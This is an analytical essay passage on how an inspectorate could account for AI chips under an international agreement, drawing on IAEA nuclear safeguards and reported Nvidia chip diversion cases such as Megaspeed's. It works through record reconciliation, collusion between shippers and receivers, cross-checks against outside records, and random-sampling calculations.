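The scrap dealer's receipt isn't enough, because it doesn't identify the chip. The IAEA's model agreement sets a fairly high standard for ending safeguards on nuclear material. The agency has to determine that the material has been consumed, diluted until it is no longer usable, or become "practicably irrecoverable". For chips, the proof would depend on the reason:

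- **Scrapping.** An inspector, or someone the inspectorate has approved, identifies the chip and then watches its destruction.
- **Fire or transport accident.** The owner keeps the remains. If the serial numbers are unreadable, inspectors can at least count the processors and compare the number with the claim.
- **Loss at sea.** The carrier's records show that the crate was on board, and the inspectorate judges that nobody can realistically recover it.
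- **Clerical error.** The maker confirms that it never issued the identity, so the entry refers to a chip that doesn't exist. If the identity belongs to a real chip, someone still has to find that chip.

Theft is harder to classify. The model agreement lists it alongside accidental loss as a reason for reducing a site's stock, which keeps that site's books accurate. But a stolen chip still works, and a police report proves only that someone reported a theft. The inspectorate could remove the chip from the site's account but keep it on a separate list of lost chips, ask the maker to put the chip's certificate on hold, and leave the case open.

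The IAEA recommends a formal report on each investigation, covering what happened, how the operator responded and how it will prevent a repeat. Someone should also check that the operator makes the changes. After an earlier leak at Thorp in 1998, an internal investigation made 28 recommendations, but Livens and Bodel found that nobody had formally recorded how far the plant implemented them. They think implementing them properly would probably have prevented the more serious leak. In the chip example, an inspector could return after a few months to check whether the factory now updates its shipping lists after repairs.

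### Who has to prove what

The repair order showed which site had lost the chip. Without that order, the factory would have said that it shipped the chip, and the data centre would have said that the chip never arrived. The undamaged seals would have fit either account, because the factory could have sealed the crate without the chip inside, or the data centre could have removed the chip after opening the crate.

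An agreement could make the sender responsible until the receiver signs for each chip, but then a dishonest receiver could steal one and deny that it arrived. If responsibility passed when a sealed crate arrived, a dishonest sender could leave a chip out. Filming the packing and unpacking would help, and so would sending an inspector to a random sample of both. When the evidence doesn't favour either side, the inspectorate should probably require an explanation from both sites and look at each one's history with other partners.

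A similar problem arises between a state and the inspectorate. There is a good case for making the state explain a missing chip, because it controls the sites, the records and access to the staff. If the inspectorate had to prove diversion, states would benefit from keeping poor records. But an honest state can't prove that a lost chip isn't running in a secret data centre, and some losses will never have an explanation.

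The IAEA's model agreement deals with this by not requiring proof of diversion. The agency's board can report a state to the UN Security Council if the agency cannot verify that there was no diversion. The board must consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

Poor accounting can also be an offence in itself. In February 2006, the European Commission issued a warning to the operator of Sellafield, the site that includes Thorp, for breaking its accounting and reporting duties. *Commission Decision of 15 February 2006 pursuant to Article 83* (2006) states explicitly that it does not find that nuclear material "was actually lost or diverted". A warning is the mildest sanction in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016).

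The operator had four months to make changes and another six to prove that they worked, according to The Irish Times' *Sellafield told its accounting 'not good'*. The European Commission repealed the decision in August 2009, according to the Polish version of its summary, *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 3 sierpnia 2009 r* (2010). Separately, a British court fined the operator £500,000 over the Thorp leak for breaching its site licence conditions.

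A chip agreement could likewise separate three findings. The mildest would be a breach of procedure, such as a missed deadline or a missing repair record. A more serious one would be that the inspectorate can't verify the state's account. The most serious would be diversion, which should need positive evidence, such as a supposedly destroyed chip at an undeclared site signing a challenge. Refusing access or forging a destruction certificate should count as non-compliance even if only one chip is missing.

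It is harder to say how many unexplained losses should lead to the second finding. A large state might exceed the significant quantity of 16 H100-equivalents, an obvious candidate for the threshold, through errors alone. Suppose its sites make two million chip movements a year and 0.1% of them produce an error. Second readings clear 1,800 of the 2,000 errors. If later steps explain 90% of the remaining 200, 20 chips are still unexplained.

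Raising the threshold in proportion to the number of movements would protect honest large states, but would also let dishonest ones divert more. It seems better to use 16 as the point at which the inspectorate must formally review the state's account, without presuming the result. The review could consider whether the losses come from one site, whether the state met its deadlines and whether inspectors saw everything they asked to see.

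### Working backwards from a found machine

An investigation can also begin when a machine turns up somewhere it shouldn't be. In November 2026, for example, Bloomberg found the serial number of a restricted Nvidia rack in Chinese loan documents. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) describes how Shanghai Shuoyao had offered the rack, a GB300 NVL72 with 72 processors, as security for a loan of 96 million yuan. The documents placed it in a Shanghai data centre. Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database and learned that the Taiwanese server builder Gigabyte had made the rack.

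Gigabyte at first declined to name the original buyer. Three days after Bloomberg's report, it said it had matched the serial numbers to late-2025 shipments to a Malaysian customer, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). It still didn't name the customer, and said it didn't know how the equipment had reached Shanghai.

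The sender's record linked a number in a loan file to a particular sale, with a date and a buyer, which narrows the search to what happened after Gigabyte shipped the rack. But the record can't show whether the customer resold the rack, lost it to thieves or never received it. Gigabyte requires written assurances from customers that they won't divert its servers, but these don't record where a server went. EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026) reports that the shipments had a licence. If so, the sender's paperwork may have been in order.

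The match also doesn't prove that the rack is in Shanghai. None of these reports describes anyone reading the serial number from the machine itself. The borrower could have copied a real number onto another rack, or used it to get a loan for a rack it didn't have. The simplest explanation is probably that the rack is there, but an inspector would want to challenge its processors, because even a genuine rack number wouldn't show that the original 72 were still inside.

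Under a chip agreement, the inspectorate could look up each processor in its register and start with the last recorded holder:

| Status in the register | What the inspectorate would examine |
|---|---|
| In the Malaysian customer's stock | The customer's latest stocktaking and the chips it claims to have |
| Missing in transit | The carrier, the seals and the earlier investigation |
| Shipped to another site | That site's receipt and any later transfers |
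| Written off | The proof of destruction and whoever approved it |

Without such a register, investigators have to ask each company in turn. Gigabyte said that neither US officials nor Taiwanese investigators had contacted it. Customs records could show where the rack went next. Earlier in November, Malaysia's trade ministry had begun working with customs to find out whether two other named companies had re-exported imported chips, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). Gigabyte hasn't said whether either company is connected to its customer. Export declarations would help if someone sent the rack abroad openly, but a smuggler might have declared it as something else or not at all.

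Tracing a found machine is also slow. About a year passed between Gigabyte's shipment and Bloomberg's report. The rack could reach the draft treaty's training limit in about nine weeks if each processor counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, as in the earlier example. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai* (2026) makes the same general point, that serial numbers often help only after the fact. This serial number became known only because a borrower included it in its loan documents.

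## When both records agree and are false

Every investigation described so far begins with a discrepancy, so if the shipper and receiver file the same false list, nobody investigates. Reconciliation therefore depends on the two parties not falsifying their records together.

How much an inspectorate learns from matching records depends on how often shippers and receivers collude in diversions. Suppose that 1% of transfers involve a diversion, that honest transfers always match, and that a diversion produces a match only if both parties are in on it. If they collude in one diversion out of ten, a match lowers the probability of a diversion from 1% to about 0.1%. If they collude in nine out of ten, a match lowers it only to about 0.9%, and the inspectorate learns almost nothing.

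### Who would lie together

The shipper and receiver are least likely to collude on a false record when they are rival states. Suppose State A reports shipping 500 chips to State B but secretly keeps two, and B confirms that it received 500. A now has two chips that aren't on its account, while B's account lists two chips that B doesn't have. B has to hide the shortfall at every stocktaking or remove the two chips from its account with a false write-off. B seems unlikely to take that risk so that a rival can have two secret chips, unless A offers something valuable in return.

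The parties could also leave two chips off both lists. B would then secretly hold those chips, and A's account would have two phantom entries for them. Collusion can move a phantom entry from one account to the other, but it can't remove the entry from both.

Rival states could still collude if both wanted to evade a limit that a third state had insisted on, or someone could bribe officials on both sides. But the bigger problem is probably that rivals rarely ship AI chips to each other directly. In the recent export-control cases, the chips allegedly went through companies in Southeast Asia, which had no reason to protect American or Chinese interests.

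Shipper and receiver records are much less independent when both sites are in one state, because the government can tell both what to report. Comparing them can still expose clerical errors and thefts by employees, which the government presumably wants to find too. But two matching records are no stronger evidence about the government's own conduct than a single statement from it. The IAEA's software matches domestic transfers far more often than foreign ones, so a high overall match rate could come mostly from domestic transfers, where a match is the weakest evidence.

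A government could also move the same chips from site to site ahead of the inspectors, using them to cover false entries in several accounts. To prevent this, inspectors would have to visit the sites at the same time or stop transfers between them during the inspection.

A firm and its foreign subsidiary can have a common interest. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing power, has a Malaysian subsidiary called Speedmatrix, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). If a parent like this shipped chips to its subsidiary, two states would file separate reports, but the same managers could have supplied the figures for both.

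An inspectorate should therefore ask who owns each site and treat sites with a common owner as one party. But ownership can be disputed. In December 2025, Nvidia said that Megaspeed was owned and operated entirely outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, reported in September 2026 that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

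A seller that doesn't want to know where its products end up can send an accurate list, receive an accurate confirmation, and ask no further questions. The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in a statement to Congress on 1 December 2026 that the company had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them to China. A rule based on what the seller believes gives sellers a reason not to look too closely. This doesn't show that Nvidia avoided looking, and the company did send people to inspect Megaspeed's sites. But Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that Megaspeed won Nvidia's official approval within four days of its creation in 2023, so Nvidia can't have had much time for checks before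 approving it.

### Three failures behind a match

There are three ways for chips to escape while the transfer records show nothing wrong:

| Failure | What the records contain | Can comparing them reveal it? | Where the phantom entry is |
|---|---|---|---|
| False receipt | The receiver confirms chips that never arrived | Only if the sender's list is honest and the receiver can't copy it | Receiver's account |
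| Undeclared onward movement | Both lists are true, and the chips leave later without a record | No | Receiver's account |
| Chips never declared | Nothing | No | None |

Hiding the sender's list, as the matching procedure does, works against a receiver acting alone. If the sender helps the receiver, attestation can still make a false receipt hard to produce.

When chips are moved on after a declared transfer, there is no false transfer record to find. Comparing records could help only if the next site declared the chips, which would then appear there as unexpected identities. A secret data centre wouldn't declare them. Most of the alleged smuggling through Southeast Asia seems to be of this kind, including the Super Micro case, where replica servers were allegedly used to hide the absence of machines that had already been moved on.

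A buyer can also lie about its intentions. Fortune (2025) reported that Singapore had charged three men with fraud for allegedly misrepresenting who would use servers that may contain Nvidia chips. In November 2026, Singapore charged another executive over purchases of 917 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Servers bought this way could arrive at the stated address with every serial number correct. The false statement would be about where the servers go next, and no one would have filed a record of that transfer yet.

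Undeclared chips are the hardest to find. They might come from stock that predates the agreement or from a secret production run. Because they were never recorded, they leave no entry for a missing chip, and even a perfect stocktaking at every declared site would miss them.

### The dispute over Megaspeed's chips

The US government has been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed smuggled Nvidia chips to China, which Megaspeed denies. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) reports that the authorities had not established any export-control violation as of 1 December 2026. If chips did go to China, they most likely went after Megaspeed received them, so the dispute has been about how many chips Megaspeed received and how many it still has.

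The best-known figure is Megaspeed's 136,000 GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion. EconoTimes describes more than 136,000 as acquired since 2023, but the figure comes from customs records. Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), which summarizes Bloomberg's 23 December 2025 coverage, reports that the figure covers imports into Malaysia and Indonesia from 2023 to November 2025. More than half were Blackwells, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China, so Megaspeed had imported at least 68,000 of them. The records show that the chips entered those two countries but not where they went next.

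When Nvidia's staff visited Megaspeed's data centres, they saw only a few thousand Blackwells, according to inventory details that US officials received. Nvidia nevertheless said in mid-November 2025 that its visits had confirmed the GPUs "are where they are supposed to be". It later said it had also inspected separate warehouses, but declined to say whether the chips there accounted for the difference. By mid-December, it said it had identified "substantially" all the products and would visit again.

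Even if that word meant 99%, Nvidia would not have found 1,360 of the 136,000 chips. If each counted as only one H100-equivalent, they would total 85 times the illustrative significant quantity of 16.

A second gap emerged on 10 November 2026. Nvidia had given US officials a count of the chips that its hardware partners sold to Megaspeed. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported Bloomberg's finding that this count was 50,000 too low. The error was in a count of sales, so it doesn't show that 50,000 chips are missing. Nvidia may not have known about every server its partners sold. But an inspector who relied on Nvidia's count could have found every chip it included and still have overlooked 50,000 others.

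The same article reports that Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after the date Nvidia gives for its ban on selling or shipping anything to the company. Nvidia says the ban is still in force and that the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send parts and replacements. A distributor could have bought the chips before the ban and delivered them afterwards. Unlike the import total, the shippers' lists would show whether that happened.

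Bloomberg also contacted the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia told Washington it had visited, and two said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment. Nvidia's account and the operators' could both be true if the hardware had moved since the visits, or if another tenant had installed it under its own name. A dated list of the chips Nvidia saw at each site would make it possible to check.

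On 12 November 2026, Megaspeed responded to the renewed allegations by saying that it had cooperated with US inspections and took export controls seriously, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). It had also hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and independently verify its compliance.

A census could settle much of the dispute, but only if the firm compares its count with a list that Megaspeed didn't write. If it counts only the GPUs Megaspeed shows it, the count will be accurate but won't reveal how many are missing. The firm would need serial numbers from Nvidia and all the server builders, and it would have to open every box. Megaspeed is also paying for the census and knows it is coming, so outsiders would have good reason to want their own sample of the results.

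On 23 November, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other entities on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. They now need a US licence to buy advanced chips, and the department will normally refuse one. The filing cites a "significant risk" of the entities "being or becoming involved" in diversion, which is weaker than a finding that they diverted anything. Megaspeed had already denied wrongdoing and said it complied with all applicable laws. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the rule covered chips made outside the United States, but the department insisted it did.

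The listing came 17 months after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sales list. Nvidia did so in June 2025, a month after investigators asked it for sales records. An inspectorate may likewise need the power to stop deliveries on suspicion alone. But stopping new deliveries doesn't help find the chips that have already arrived.

IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026) reports that Huang gave more detail to a Senate committee on 3 December 2026. He said that Nvidia's teams had found no evidence to support the diversion claims, but that some equipment was still in boxes awaiting installation. Nvidia's general counsel stopped shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team inspect some of those boxes. In written testimony, Huang said, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China."

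Finding no evidence of diversion does not show that the chips were in the boxes. The boxes could have held what Megaspeed said they did, and there may have been commercial reasons for keeping them closed, but an accountant can treat the contents of a closed box only as the owner's claim.

Internal Megaspeed records don't resolve the matter either. *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2 December 2026) describes Reuters' review of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. The $13.3 billion total includes deposits, amendments and overlapping deals, and Reuters couldn't establish which deals went ahead. The documents don't show hardware reaching China.

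The records also use inconsistent units. Two entries from March 2025 cover 615 "computing modules" and 440 "systems", which add up to 8,440 GPUs if each is a server with eight, or 75,960 if each is a rack with 72. Another agreement lists its hardware in petaflops, a unit of computing speed. Nobody can reconcile these entries with 136,000 imported GPUs without knowing what is in each machine.

### Records from outside the transfer

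To expose an agreement between liars, an inspectorate needs a record from someone who had no reason to join in the lie. The most useful one is probably the maker's list of every chip it has produced, because it is the only common record that can reveal chips nobody declared. The inspectorate would subtract everything it can account for:

chips without a holder = produced − declared at sites − in transit − certified destroyed

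Suppose a maker has produced 1,000,000 chips. Sites declare 940,000, another 10,000 are in transit, and inspectors have certified the destruction of 30,000. That leaves 20,000 chips unaccounted for, and the inspectorate knows which ones they are. Some could be held legally, because the draft treaty wouldn't require states to declare clusters of 16 H100-equivalents or fewer. But 20,000 H100s would fill at least 1,250 such clusters, so the inspectorate could reasonably ask who bought them.

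This calculation can't find phantom entries, since it counts them as declared chips. It also needs a list of chip identities recorded at the packaging plant. Nvidia's missing 50,000 suggest that a maker's sales figures are a poor substitute for that list when other companies sell the finished servers.

The maker might be lying too, especially if its government ordered a secret production run. The inspectorate could then compare the production list with the maker's purchases of wafers and memory. If three suppliers each had an independent 10% chance of helping to falsify the records, there would be a 0.1% chance that all three would help. A state that controlled all three could order them to help, so records of purchases from foreign suppliers are better evidence.

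Customs data can confirm that chips entered a country, as the Malaysian and Indonesian records did for Megaspeed. They are much weaker evidence of onward movement, because a company that imports chips legally has little reason to hide them on arrival but a strong reason to hide them if it later smuggles them out.

C4ADS used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total. The research organisation Epoch AI cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved over $1 billion of AI chips between April and July 2025. The figures don't cover the same routes, but the gap suggests that trade records capture only a small part of the smuggling. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the total, because it could count only chips that the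 documents explicitly mentioned.

To improve its export records, Malaysia began in July 2025 to require permits and at least 30 days' notice for all exports of high-performance US AI chips. This should improve the records of companies that export openly, and it makes an unannounced export an offence in itself. Catching a smuggler who mislabels the cargo would still require inspecting the crates.

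Sometimes the best evidence comes from records unrelated to export control. In the article that The Straits Times republished on 2 December 2026, The New York Times traced nearly 400 Nvidia servers to companies in China with ties to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, and her family. Most contained H100 or H200 chips, and 28 contained Blackwells. As in the Gigabyte trace, the reporters got the serial numbers from loan documents and looked them up on Super Micro's and Gigabyte's websites. A borrower has a reason to describe its collateral accurately, even if it would rather US officials didn't know about it.

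Super Micro said that it did not do business with these companies. That could easily be true, because servers often pass through several distributors. The discovery doesn't settle the argument over Megaspeed's stock. If each server has eight GPUs, 400 servers hold about 3,200, a small fraction of 136,000. A family connection between companies also doesn't prove that a particular machine passed from one to the other. An inspectorate could check loan registers, insurance policies and warranty claims regularly instead of waiting for journalists to do so.

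Electricity contracts can set an upper limit on how many chips a site could be running. Bridge Data Centers, a landlord in Malaysia, reassigned 68.4 megawatts of capacity from Megaspeed to another customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. If 1,600 H100s need about 2 megawatts, 68.4 megawatts could run about 55,000. That capacity alone could not have run all the imported GPUs, but Megaspeed also used other sites. GPUs in boxes need no electricity, so power records are more useful for testing a claim that many chips are installed and working.

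For running chips, a location check would be more direct. Shanghai is about 3,700 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a signal needs at least 25 milliseconds to get there and back. If a verifier in Kuala Lumpur receives a valid reply from a chip within 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 km and can't be in Shanghai. The limited accuracy of such checks wouldn't matter over these distances. They can't locate chips that are still in boxes, so someone has to open the boxes to check those.

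### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors can rarely open every box, but they don't need to if many chips are missing. Suppose a site's account lists N chips, of which d are false items (phantom entries or replicas). The inspectors pick n entries at random and ask to see those chips. Each false item has a chance of 1 − n/N of staying out of the sample, so the chance that all d stay out is approximately:

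(1 − n/N)<sup>d</sup>

If β is the highest chance of missing them all that the inspectorate will accept, the sample it needs is:

n ≈ N(1 − β<sup>1/d</sup>)

For a site with 10,000 chips, 100 of them false, and a β of 5%:

n ≈ 10,000 × (1 − 0.05<sup>1/100</sup>) ≈ 295

The formula errs slightly on the safe side. The exact chance that a sample of 295 misses all 100 false items is about 4.9%.

Small diversions need far larger samples. The table uses the same β of 5%, with rounded results:

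| False items | Sample from 10,000 chips | Sample from 136,000 chips |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 30 | 407 |
| 100 | 295 | 4,010 |
| 16 | 1,710 | 23,200 |
| 1 | 9,500 | 129,000 |

To detect the loss of 16 H100s, inspectors would have to check about one chip in six. That is a lot to inspect by hand, but software can challenge running chips in bulk. A sensible approach would be to attest every running chip and use sampling to check chips in storage and to confirm that the running ones are physically there.

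Large gaps are comparatively easy to find by sampling. If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 imported GPUs had been missing, a random sample of ten would have had about a 99% chance of including at least one of them. But the inspectors would have needed a complete list to sample from. If someone had left those 50,000 off the list, no sample from it could have included them.

Sampling from the register finds chips that are listed but absent. The inspectors should also pick chips on the site at random and look them up in the register, to find any that are present but not listed.

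The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise a false item when they see one. If their test catches it only with probability p, they need to divide the sample size by p. With a test that catches half of all replicas, they would need to sample about 590 items instead of 295. If the inspectors only read stickers and the stickers are all in place, p is zero and no sample is large enough.

The inspectorate must draw the sample itself. Otherwise, an operator with 9,900 real chips and 100 false items could choose 295 real ones every time, and the chance of missing the diversion would be 100% instead of 5%. Letting the operator see a random sample in advance is almost as bad. A sample of 295 would contain about three false items on average, so the operator would only have to bring about three chips back from the secret site before the inspectors arrived.

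The inspectors should therefore arrive unannounced and reveal the selected identities only after they have stopped all movement into or out of the site. They should allow a short, fixed time to find each chip. If the operator refuses to open a box, the inspectors should record the chip as not verified and investigate. If they chose another box instead, the operator could remove every false item from the sample by refusing to show it.

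States may worry that inspectors will use "random" samples as an excuse to look at sensitive equipment. To prevent this, the inspectorate and the state could each choose a secret random number and exchange hashes of them. At the site, they would reveal the numbers and combine them to generate the sample. Neither side could steer the selection, because each would have committed to its number before learning the other's. The inspectorate would still have to fix the list of chips before the exchange, so that the operator couldn't see the sample and then remove an entry it didn't want checked.
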